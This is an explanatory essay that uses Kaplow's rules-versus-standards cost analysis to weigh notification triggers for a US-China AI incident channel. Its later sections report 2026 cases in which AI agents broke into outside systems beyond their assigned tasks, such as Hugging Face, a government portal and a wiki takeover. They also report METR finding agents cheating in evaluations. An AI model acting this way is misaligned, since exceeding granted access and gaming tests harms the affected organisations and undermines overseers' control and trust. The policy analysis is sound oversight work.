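# Rules or standards for reporting rare and dissimilar AI emergencies

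## What is an AI emergency notification trigger, and what makes it a rule or a standard?

An AI emergency notification trigger is the clause of an international agreement that specifies which AI events a government must report to other governments. States have agreed on such clauses for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and military movements. The question became practical for AI on 25 September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington and the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The drafters of a trigger for this channel can list the reportable events in advance, or they can write a general test for officials to apply when something happens.

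### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two governments have published very little about the channel. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com printed the AI passage alongside the Chinese version in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American passage creates a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promises a next exchange "by November 2026", and says the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council published almost the same sentences on the Saturday, but with "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November".

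Neither passage defines an incident, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out this omission in the fact sheet. Neither passage obliges a government to use the channel, and the two countries have not yet agreed on when they must use it.

Five days before the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He later spoke of a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

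Outside analysts have suggested more definite triggers. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital having to close after an AI system accidentally attacks its computers. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents by origin into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion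 or a market crash.

These candidates often cover different events. Stealing a model does not shut down a hospital that day, and an agent can enter a website without damaging anything.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in November but apparently did not settle what would trigger a notification, at least in public. On 11 November, Bessent said Washington still hoped to build a risk-notification channel with Beijing around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes could find no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The two leaders then met for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

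The AI result that Bessent reported afterwards concerned a different subject. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even that understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither article mentions the incident channel. A Bloomberg account, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, comes closest, with a passing reference to a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of threats. The governments may have agreed on a threshold privately, but press coverage into the last week of November gives no sign of it. The next likely occasion for the two leaders is the Group of 20 summit in Miami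 in December.

### What a notification duty does

Under a duty to notify, someone observes an event, someone decides whether the agreement covers it, and someone in another government receives the message and acts on it. The trigger governs only the decision about coverage, so a well-drafted trigger achieves little if the other steps fail.

With AI, the observer will often be a company. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The operator was a private American firm, and the system served a foreign government. Triolo therefore argues that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could settle on a threshold for notifying each other.

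Officials make the decision by comparing what the company has told them with the words of the trigger. Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

A notification also needs someone to receive it. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, as The Straits Times notes in its article on the proposed alert system. In the same article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University asks for designated points of contact and emergency communication procedures, along with a protocol for classifying incidents. The right recipient may depend on the event. Sisson, for example, wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command-and-control systems.

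A notification mainly gives its recipient information about intent. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts imagine an AI system disrupting the network through which a country commands its nuclear forces, or setting off a military operation in cyberspace. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. In a less extreme case, the researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message that the agents have escaped from an experiment can provide that assurance if it arrives early and the recipient believes it.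 The warning also tells engineers what to look for, so they can disconnect the affected machines and search for the same intruder elsewhere.

### Rules, standards and the time at which a law gets its content

In *Rules versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how legislators should frame legal commands, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Legislators give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, from whoever applies it to what people did. Many people would instead call a precise law a rule and a vague one a standard.

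His example is a speed limit. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway is a rule. Legislators have decided in advance how fast is too fast, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A law against driving at an excessive speed on an expressway is a standard, because the court must also decide whether the car's speed was excessive on that road. The court may well conclude that anything above 55 was excessive. The two laws would then prohibit the same driving, but a driver under the standard would have to guess the limit or learn it later.

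A rule is a legal command whose content someone decides before anyone acts, so that only the facts remain to be established. A standard is one whose content someone decides when applying it to an event. (The word does not refer here to technical standards, such as the specifications engineers write for testing a model.) A listed trigger is a notification trigger that takes the form of a rule by naming a type of event or a measurable threshold. The distinction matters for economics because someone has to give a rule its content only once, but has to repeat that work each time a standard is applied. Kaplow's comparison of costs starts from this difference.

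Speeding cases go to court, but agreements between governments often provide for nothing comparable. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) observes that the September arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism. The official who must decide whether to send a warning is therefore the first person to decide what a standard requires. The other government may interpret the standard differently weeks later, after learning of an event that nobody reported.

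By this definition, the proposals for the US-China channel include both rules and standards. Bessent's "serious incident" is a standard, and so is Chan's serious physical or economic harm, although the hospital in his example would be a listed trigger if it stood alone. Triolo's unauthorised access is close to a rule, since an investigator can establish from records whether an agent got in and whether it had permission. In VOA's summary, Sisson's remark covers nuclear command systems "or similarly critical infrastructure", which combines a rule and a standard. The difference is a matter of degree, and a single sentence in a treaty can settle some of its content in advance and leave the rest to be decided later.

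Both moments also appear in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes a standing body with four functions: developing shared definitions and taxonomies of AI incidents, exchanging information routinely, establishing notification procedures, and holding consultations and reviews after an incident. Officials could write the content of a listed trigger when they develop the shared definitions. They could use the consultations and reviews to argue about whether a past event had met a standard, and perhaps agree on an answer for the next one.

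### Why a rule need not be simple

A test settled in advance need not be crude. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver imagined three ways for a regulator to say who may fly a commercial aircraft. The first bars everyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third bars anyone who falls into one of a set of categories, with tables listing the combinations of medical and flying-experience values that count.

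The age version is clear and takes seconds to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of sixty-one and lets some unfit pilots of fifty keep flying. The risk version expresses what the regulator cares about, but two examiners may disagree about the same pilot. The tables could match the regulator's aim closely and still leave examiners little to argue about, but they would be laborious to draw up and use.

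In Kaplow's terms, the birthday and the tables are both rules because the regulator has settled their content before any pilot applies. They differ in complexity, meaning the number of distinctions the law draws between cases. Standards vary in complexity too. An examiner applying the "unreasonable risk" test might consider only a pilot's eyesight, or might review the pilot's entire medical history. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question from when the law's content is settled. This distinction matters for the common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. People who make this complaint often compare a simple rule with a standard applied with great care. Part of the standard's apparent advantage then comes from its detail, which a more complex rule could also have.

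### One AI trigger in two forms

The same contrast is possible for AI. The two illustrative clauses below put Triolo's suggestion, then Bessent's, into treaty language.

Under the intrusion rule, each government shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system under its jurisdiction has gained access to a computer system in the other's territory without the owner's permission.

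*The serious-threat standard:* Each government shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning of an incident involving an AI system under its jurisdiction that seriously threatens the other's national security.

Both triggers set the same 24-hour deadline and differ only in how they describe the event. (For a nuclear command network, 24 hours would be far too long.) If an American company's agent escapes from a test and spends four minutes inside a provincial weather archive in China, the intrusion rule requires the duty official in Washington to check whether the agent got in without permission and, if it did, to send the message. Under the serious-threat standard, the official must check the same facts and then judge how serious the threat is. One official might see a nuisance, while another might see evidence that the agent could get into a power company. If thieves instead copy an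 American model that is unusually good at breaking into Chinese networks, the standard probably requires a warning about the theft itself, whereas the intrusion rule requires none until somebody uses the model.

Either clause could be simple or complex, as Diver's aviation regulator found with pilots:

| | Drafters settle the content in advance (rule) | Officials settle the content when an event occurs (standard) |
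|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Any unauthorised access by an AI system to a computer in the other country | "Serious threat", where the official asks only whether an essential service stopped working |
| **Complex** | A table that combines the kind of computer, the number of agents, the hours of access and the type of data | "Serious threat", where the official weighs the cause, the target, the likely spread and the state of relations between the two countries |

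If AI emergencies are rare and unlike one another, trying to list them in advance may take more effort than it saves, which is a reason to prefer the serious-threat standard. But governments have a reason to prefer the intrusion rule, or a longer list of the same kind, if they cannot verify what happens in each other's laboratories and do not trust each other to judge in good faith. The choice of trigger depends on which reason is stronger.

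## How does Kaplow compare the costs of rules and standards?

Kaplow adds up what everyone spends on a law, from drafting it to applying it in court, and compares the total for a rule with the total for a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply. Those latter costs recur each time the law is used, so the comparison depends heavily on how often that happens.

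Diver, and Ehrlich and Posner in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), had already made several of these points about legal costs and behaviour. Diver's ideal regulator would estimate the social costs and benefits of every possible wording of a rule and choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

### Who pays at each stage

One of Kaplow's examples is a law on hazardous chemicals. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry that restates the 1992 argument, compares the two laws at three stages.

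The government pays at the first stage, when it writes the law. To produce the list, it must commission studies of the substances and decide how much of each is safe. A legislature that bans hazardous substances without listing them avoids this work, at least until the first case.

At the second stage, people decide how to act, and they pay for any advice they take. A firm subject to the list only has to look up its chemical. Under the standard, the firm may have to study the chemical itself and then predict how a court would judge it. Some firms will decide this is too much trouble and guess.

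An authority applies the law at the third stage, usually because something has gone wrong. The court and the parties share the expense. With a list, they only have to establish what the firm released, but under the standard they must also work out whether the substance was hazardous, perhaps with expert witnesses on both sides.

A notification trigger has the same three stages. In the first, negotiators drafting the intrusion rule would have to agree, for instance, on whether an AI agent that guesses a weak password has "permission", and whether a server that a Chinese company rents in Singapore counts as a computer in China. The duty official and any lawyers or engineers the official consults bear the cost of the second stage, and anyone who later reviews the decision bears the cost of the third.

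Kaplow counts all these costs equally, whoever bears them, but notes, citing Diver, that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. A regulator that saves a month of drafting by writing a vague law, which a thousand firms must then work out how to interpret, reduces its own costs but raises the total. Negotiators could make the same mistake if other people will staff the duty desk.

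The form of the law also affects what people do. A firm that can easily find out what the law requires is more likely to comply and less likely to abandon a harmless activity for fear that a court will object. A court applying a standard may draw finer distinctions than any list, but those distinctions change behaviour only if firms can predict them. A fairly crude list can therefore produce better conduct than a standard that courts apply with great subtlety.

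### The three cases without precedent

In the appendix to the 1992 article, Kaplow expresses the comparison with a few symbols:

- k is the extra cost of writing a rule, compared with writing a standard. This is the additional drafting cost, which Kaplow calls promulgation cost.
- c is the extra cost to one person of getting advice about a standard, compared with getting advice about a rule.
- e is the extra cost of applying a standard in one proceeding, compared with applying a rule.
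- n is the number of actors, meaning the people or firms who do whatever the law regulates.
- p is the probability that an actor causes harm, which leads to a proceeding.

The first three are differences in cost between a rule and a standard. Advice and trials also cost something under a rule, but any costs that are the same under both cancel out.

In the first case, nobody takes advice under either law. People then behave the same way under both, because they know equally little about each. If n actors each have a probability p of causing harm, the authority can expect np proceedings. Each proceeding costs e more under the standard, so the standard's extra cost is npe. The rule's extra cost is k, which the drafters pay once. The rule therefore costs more in total when

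k > npe.

As an invented example, if writing the rule takes 400 more staff-days than writing the standard, and each proceeding takes 40 more staff-days under the standard, the two laws will have required the same total number of staff-days after ten proceedings. The rule saves staff-days overall only from the eleventh proceeding onward.

In the second case, everybody takes advice under both laws. Behaviour is again the same under both, this time because everyone knows what the law requires. But the standard now costs each actor an extra c, including actors who never harm anyone. The rule costs more when

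k > nc + npe.

The value of p may be lower here than in the first case, since people who understand the law may take better precautions. The important change is the new term, nc, which grows with the number of people who have to think about the law, no matter how few of them appear before an authority.

In the third case, people take advice under the rule but not under the standard, because the advice is worth more than it costs under the rule but less than it costs under the standard.

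A dry cleaner with an unfamiliar solvent illustrates this, again with invented numbers. The solvent has a one in four chance of being hazardous. Safe disposal takes 10 staff-days. If the firm pours a hazardous solvent down the drain, it must pay for harm worth 20 staff-days on average. A firm that knows nothing more will use the drain, because its expected liability is a quarter of 20, or 5 staff-days, which is less than 10. A firm that knows whether the solvent is hazardous will use safe disposal only when it is, which takes an average of a quarter of 10, or 2.5 staff-days. Advice therefore saves the firm an average of 2.5 staff-days.

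Suppose that looking up the solvent on a list takes one staff-day, while working out what a court would say takes three, so c is 2. The firm will look up the solvent under the rule, for a net gain of 1.5 staff-days, but under the standard it will guess and sometimes pollute.

The rule's advantage now includes this net gain of 1.5 for every firm, so the rule costs more than it is worth only when k exceeds 1.5n + npe. If better-informed firms cause fewer accidents, the authority also saves the ordinary cost of the proceedings it no longer has to hold, which makes the rule slightly more attractive.

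The net gain in this case cannot exceed c. The dry cleaner would get advice under the standard too if it were worth more than three staff-days (the second case), and would not look at the list if advice were worth less than one (the first case). The table below gives the break-even point for each case, with p kept at 1 in 100 for simplicity.

| Who takes advice | What the rule saves per actor, in staff-days | Actors needed to repay 400 staff-days of drafting | Proceedings to expect from that many actors |
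|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everybody, but only under the rule | 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 | about 211 | about 2 |
| Everybody, under both laws | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | about 167 | fewer than 2 |

When people take legal advice, a rule can save enough to cover its drafting cost after a couple of proceedings. It may do so even before the first proceeding, because most of the saving comes from actors who never cause trouble. The number of court cases can therefore be a poor guide to how much a rule would be used. Kaplow notes that a common activity may produce few reported cases because harm is unlikely, the authorities rarely detect it, or the parties settle. A rule may also work so well that people comply and few cases reach court.

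Real populations will contain a mixture of the three groups. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, summarises the model and points out that the choice then depends on the size of each group and on what each gains under the two laws. (He is the son of the Posner who wrote with Ehrlich.)

### Dry cleaners and rare chemicals

Kaplow uses the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids as an example of conduct that suits a rule. Many small businesses produce the same few kinds of waste, and most could not work out its environmental effects themselves. If they all tried, each would pay for the same research, and courts would repeat it too. It is much cheaper for the government to study the question once and publish the permitted methods of disposal.

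Kaplow contrasts these businesses with users of rare substances. A government could study every way someone might dispose of every uncommon chemical, but most of that research would go unused because the situations would never occur. Under a general ban on hazardous releases, no one needs to do the research until someone has such a chemical to dispose of.

Frequency also affects how carefully to draft. The value of k is partly a choice, since a government can order a quick or a thorough study. A thorough study makes more sense when thousands of firms will use the result. A court deciding a single unusual dispute has much less reason to spend heavily on a precise answer, which future firms may be unable to predict anyway. Kaplow concludes that rules will often be more detailed in practice than standards, as tax codes and safety regulations are.

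### What precedent changes

The three cases assume that every authority decides without relying on earlier decisions. Courts usually do consult them, and a decision that settles later cases is called a precedent. Once a court has ruled that a solvent is hazardous, other firms can look up the ruling and later courts can follow it, so the standard has become a rule for that solvent. Kaplow observes that less formal statements can have some of the same effect. A public statement by an enforcement agency may guide people, and so may a government study that everyone expects a court to rely on.

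If nobody takes advice, the authority now pays e only once, in the first proceeding. The rule costs more when

k > e.

With the earlier numbers, the comparison is 400 staff-days against 40. The rule never pays for itself, however many cases follow.

If everyone takes advice, the first ruling also ends the need for expensive advice, but until then each actor still incurs the extra c. The rule costs more when k exceeds those early advice costs plus e. At 2 staff-days per firm, 180 firms would spend 360 staff-days on advice before the first ruling, and the proceeding would add 40. That total of 400 equals k, so the rule costs less if more than 180 firms have to take advice before the court decides.

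More firms act before the first ruling when the activity is common. Suppose the ruling arrives after three years. If ten firms a year face the question, they spend 60 staff-days on extra advice by then, and the standard still takes much less work than the rule, even with the 40 staff-days for the proceeding. If 100 firms a year face it, they spend 600, and the government should have written the rule at the start. The same reasoning applies when firms would take advice only under a rule, but the delay then leads to less extra advice and more avoidable pollution, because every firm that acts before the ruling is guessing.

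Rare conduct may never reach an authority. With 20 actors and a 1 in 100 chance of harm from each, the probability of at least one proceeding is about 18 per cent. The drafters of a rule must put in the full effort k regardless. Under a standard, the expected extra work of applying it is only about 7 staff-days, because usually nobody has to apply it.

Deciding whether one solvent is hazardous should take similar research whoever does it, so the tenfold gap between k and e makes most sense if the drafters must deal with a long list and the court with a single item. If a list of ten solvents takes 40 staff-days for each, k is 400. A court applying the standard investigates only the solvents that come before it, and each ruling settles only one, so precedent saves no work on the others. If all ten eventually reach court, the rulings will have taken as much work as the list, and people will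 have waited longer for the answers. If only two ever do, the standard has avoided most of the work. So even with precedent, the comparison depends on how often people encounter each item on the list.

Kaplow doubts the value of waiting for precedents when an important question is already in view. Waiting helps mainly because more information may emerge, but many courts set precedents knowing little more than the legislature did at the outset, and each case provides only one observation. Commissioning a study would often be a better way to learn. Rules can also be revised, as agencies and legislatures regularly do with detailed regulations and tax codes. The prospect of revision makes a rule somewhat less valuable, but people can still use its guidance in the meantime.

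The precedents for a notification trigger could come from the reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose. A review would reduce the next duty official's work only if it ended with a recorded answer, such as "an agent inside a power company's billing system was a serious threat".

### Where the numbers would come from

Posner doubts that legislatures can seriously make this comparison. They would need to know the cost of drafting, the price of advice, the probability of an accident with and without advice, and the harm each accident would cause. A legislature that had studied the problem thoroughly enough to know all of this would also know what the rule should require, so it could write the rule immediately and standards would have no purpose.

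A smaller study might reveal only which form of law to use. But the legislature would first have to decide whether that study was worth the effort or whether a guess would do, and deciding that sensibly might take another study, with no obvious end to the regress. Posner accepts that this problem affects economic reasoning in general without refuting it. He thinks it is harder to ignore here, because the reason for choosing one form of law over the other is to save lawmakers and courts effort. He also finds little sign that they reason in Kaplow's way. Legislatures mostly copy older laws, he writes, and courts tend to derive a rule when earlier cases agree and to assert a standard when the cases are few or inconsistent.

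This is a good reason not to trust a precise answer from the formula, though the problem matters less when the quantities are far apart. If nobody takes advice and k is 400, a rule is not worthwhile for two expected proceedings but clearly is for 1,000, whether e is 40 or 60. Near the break-even point, a guess is not good enough. Copying also changes the result, because negotiators who can borrow a list from an earlier agreement will face a much smaller k than those who have to invent one.

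Some of these quantities can be measured. Diver imagined giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who would have to use a rule. The average time or money they spent on an answer would indicate how hard the wording was to apply, which is close to what c represents, and the share of answers that agreed would indicate how clear it was. Diver warned that such measures would be expensive and imperfect. For an AI trigger, the sample could be as small as a few duty officials in each capital, who would work through invented incidents first under the intrusion rule and then under the serious-threat standard.

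### What the inequalities take for granted

The basic comparison assumes that the drafters of a rule and the authority applying a standard would choose the same content, as in the speed-limit example, so that only the cost of determining it differs. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out one possible advantage of waiting. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses a regulator who does not know how much compliance will cost each firm. Under a standard, the regulator can infer those costs from what the firms do first and then set more suitable requirements. An official facing an AI emergency would likewise know things that the negotiators did not, especially if nobody had foreseen that kind of event.

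The inequalities also assume that the authority is unbiased. A biased authority might abuse the discretion that a standard gives it, and e would be low for a quick, self-serving decision because it measures only the time the authority spends. The actors' incentives also matter. In the dry-cleaning example, the firm pays for the harm it causes, so it buys advice when doing so is also worthwhile for society. Kaplow notes that private and social incentives match in this way when actors are strictly liable and courts make no predictable errors. In emergency reporting, one government decides how much to spend on finding out whether it should warn another, but the other may suffer most of the harm if no warning is sent.

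Finally, the comparison assumes an authority that reviews decisions after the event, and the US-China channel has none so far. Without one, e drops out of the calculation and no precedents are set. If officials decided without advice, the standard would then look cheaper however many emergencies occurred, because nobody would ever do the work of giving it content. If they did take advice, the only saving left to set against k would be nc, the cost of the extra advice they need under a standard when deciding whether to send a warning.

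## How often would a trigger be applied if AI emergencies are rare?

Officials would apply a notification trigger much more often than emergencies occurred, because they would also have to check incidents that turned out to be minor. As Kaplow points out, each check adds to the work a standard requires, even if nobody ever enforces the standard. The rarity of emergencies is therefore a reason to choose a standard only if these checks are rare too.

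### Emergencies, notifications and screened events

An emergency is an event that another government needs to know about. A notification is a warning that a government sends. A screened event is any incident that someone has to check against the trigger, whether or not it turns out to be an emergency. For example, a duty desk in Washington might screen 200 events in a year, send five notifications, and later learn that two of the events were emergencies. The five notifications could cover both emergencies, one or neither.

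OpenAI's review of its own agents gives a rough idea of how few incidents are severe compared with the amount of activity that has to be checked. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began analysing about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity, a process that could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These notices went from a company to the organisations concerned, so they are not diplomatic notifications. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that most of the activity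 OpenAI had reviewed was routine research on public websites, though it had to be reviewed to establish that.

Developers would do much of the screening under an international agreement, since they can see what their own agents have done. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI introduced in September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. This process takes staff time even when OpenAI publishes nothing, and a government official might then have to check the same case again.

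Some of these decisions are hard. In May, OpenAI agents took over a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where outside researchers later found about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the wiki episode as a research finding but the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. It did not disclose the wiki episode until the researchers published their report in September.

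Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's statement that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The Next Web replies that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines. A list of reportable events that included "agents posting on outside websites without permission" would have made it easy to decide whether to report the incident. Without such a list, staff have to judge whether each strange episode is serious enough to report. OpenAI hopes to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other companies and regulators.

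### What the checks add to the cost of a standard

The invented figures that illustrated Kaplow's formulas can also describe a notification trigger, with screened events in place of firms. In this example, one in 100 screened events proves to be an emergency. The rule still takes 400 extra staff-days to write, while the standard adds 2 staff-days for each check (c) and 40 for each review after an emergency.

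On average, each screened event therefore takes 2.4 more staff-days under the standard than under the rule. The rule saves work overall after about 167 screened events, fewer than two of which would be emergencies. If checks took equally long under both triggers, the break-even point would be 1,000 screened events, including ten emergencies. Negotiators who considered only emergencies would therefore overestimate the break-even point by a factor of six.

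The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Screened events needed to repay the drafting | Emergencies to expect among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 167 | 1.7 |
| Drafting takes 800 extra staff-days | 333 | 3.3 |
| Drafting takes 200 | 83 | 0.8 |
| Each check takes 5 extra staff-days | 74 | 0.7 |
| Each check takes half a staff-day | 444 | 4.4 |
| Each review takes 80 extra staff-days | 143 | 1.4 |
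| Nobody reviews anything | 200 | 2 |
| One screened event in 10 is an emergency | 67 | 6.7 |
| One screened event in 1,000 is an emergency | 196 | 0.2 |

Reviews are so rare that the cost of each one makes little difference. Even if nobody ever reviews a decision, as under the present US-China arrangement, the extra advice alone justifies the drafting after 200 checks.

In the last row, which matters most here, emergencies are ten times rarer but officials screen just as many events, and the break-even point rises only from 167 events to 196. The rule will then probably break even before the first emergency. Rarity favors the standard when it reduces the number of checks, for instance because a country has few AI systems capable of causing trouble.

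The result depends much more on c, which is also hard to estimate. An engineer can dismiss many anomalies at a glance under either trigger. If nine in ten screened events are like this and only the tenth takes 2 extra staff-days, c averages 0.2, and the rule needs about 667 screened events and nearly seven emergencies to break even. But if a developer and a government each spend 2 extra staff-days on every event, c rises to 4 and the rule breaks even after about 91 events.

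How quickly officials reach the break-even point also matters, because a list of AI incidents may soon become outdated. If negotiators had to redo all the work every three years, officials would need to screen about 56 events a year to break even under the original figures. Lighter revisions would lower that number, while precedents would raise it.

There is little data on screening. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating and picked out the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. It selected the cases for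 interest and detail, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of screened events are emergencies. METR thinks routine monitoring could catch all 44. More monitoring would give officials more events to check, even if agents behaved no worse.

### Unauthorised access by AI agents in 2026

Incidents in which AI agents enter or use outside computer systems without authorisation have become common enough to count. Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had done this, often during training or testing. The table below lists the main cases.

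| What happened | Date | Who brought it to light | Delay before disclosure | Countries or organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered outside systems during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic | Up to about four months | Three organisations |
| Google's Gemini entered outside systems during a security test | May | Google | About four months | Three companies |
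| OpenAI agents took over a dormant wiki | May | Outside researchers | About four months | Germany |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 84 days until it told the Australian government | Australia |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Three days, and another four before OpenAI recognised its own agents | United States |

The Australian dates come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026), and the Google dates come from *The Tireless Threat* (2026), a newsletter article. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

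A trigger doesn't help if staff do not recognise that there is something to check, and developers were sometimes the last to understand what their agents had done. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch the same day. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face for help with some stolen credentials, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI records that agents had already obtained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and that heavy agent activity made the system unavailable on 4 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

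Affected organisations may notice even less. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory on 15 October about agents that had gone beyond their assigned research or evaluation tasks and read Indian organisations' business records. None of the organisations had detected the access. They learned of it from the AI developers, whom CERT-In did not name, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. Two outside researchers found the German wiki by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*.

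Other cases involved smaller intrusions or failed attempts. Transluce, an AI oversight lab, traced agents to an American university library and an education database in late May. It found no sign that their attempts to get past the controls had succeeded. In June, agents working on a pharmaceutical data task downloaded a public file from a test server at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI has described a model that got into a real website from the test environment of Irregular, a contractor. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models.

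The total depends on what counts as one type of incident. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* distinguishes three US government cases. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents read public information. At the Census Bureau, they obtained public data using credentials they had found online. At the Department of Education, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a hack and failed. The intrusion rule would probably cover the Census case and exclude the failed hack. Whether it covered the Securities and Exchange Commission case would depend on what counts as permission.

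On a fairly strict count, agents entered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the institute's test server, the website in Irregular's case, the Census data service and the six organisations that Anthropic and Google reported, which makes 11. CERT-In's advisory adds at least two more, bringing the total to 13, though some victims may be counted twice. Including the German wiki, where agents posted messages but may not have broken into anything, would add another.

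Deliberate attacks raise a similar problem. In September, the security firm GreyNoise described a single campaign in which attackers used AI to exploit print-management software at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Counting investigations makes more sense than counting victims when estimating the screening workload, because an official who has worked out what the attackers were doing does not have to start again for each organisation.

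### What the incident databases count

Public databases contain many more incidents, but most have little to do with emergencies between governments. The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI, added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Earlier roundups covered 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 from November to January (Atherton, 2026). The entry numbers imply another 109 from February to April.

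Only 11 of the 148 entries concern AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. In one, an AI system at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to the company's employees. In another, a Meta support bot reportedly let people take over Instagram accounts. Scams and impersonation account for 27 entries, including one about a fraudster who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand payment for a vet.

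These figures do not measure how often incidents happen. Atherton warns that editors may add an event long after it occurred, and that researching one place can produce a cluster of entries. He noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through older local coverage, which added many Kosovo entries to the latest batch. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff. The longer trend is also upward. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the database's incident reports rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more reports than all of 2024. Some of that growth may come from journalists paying more attention.

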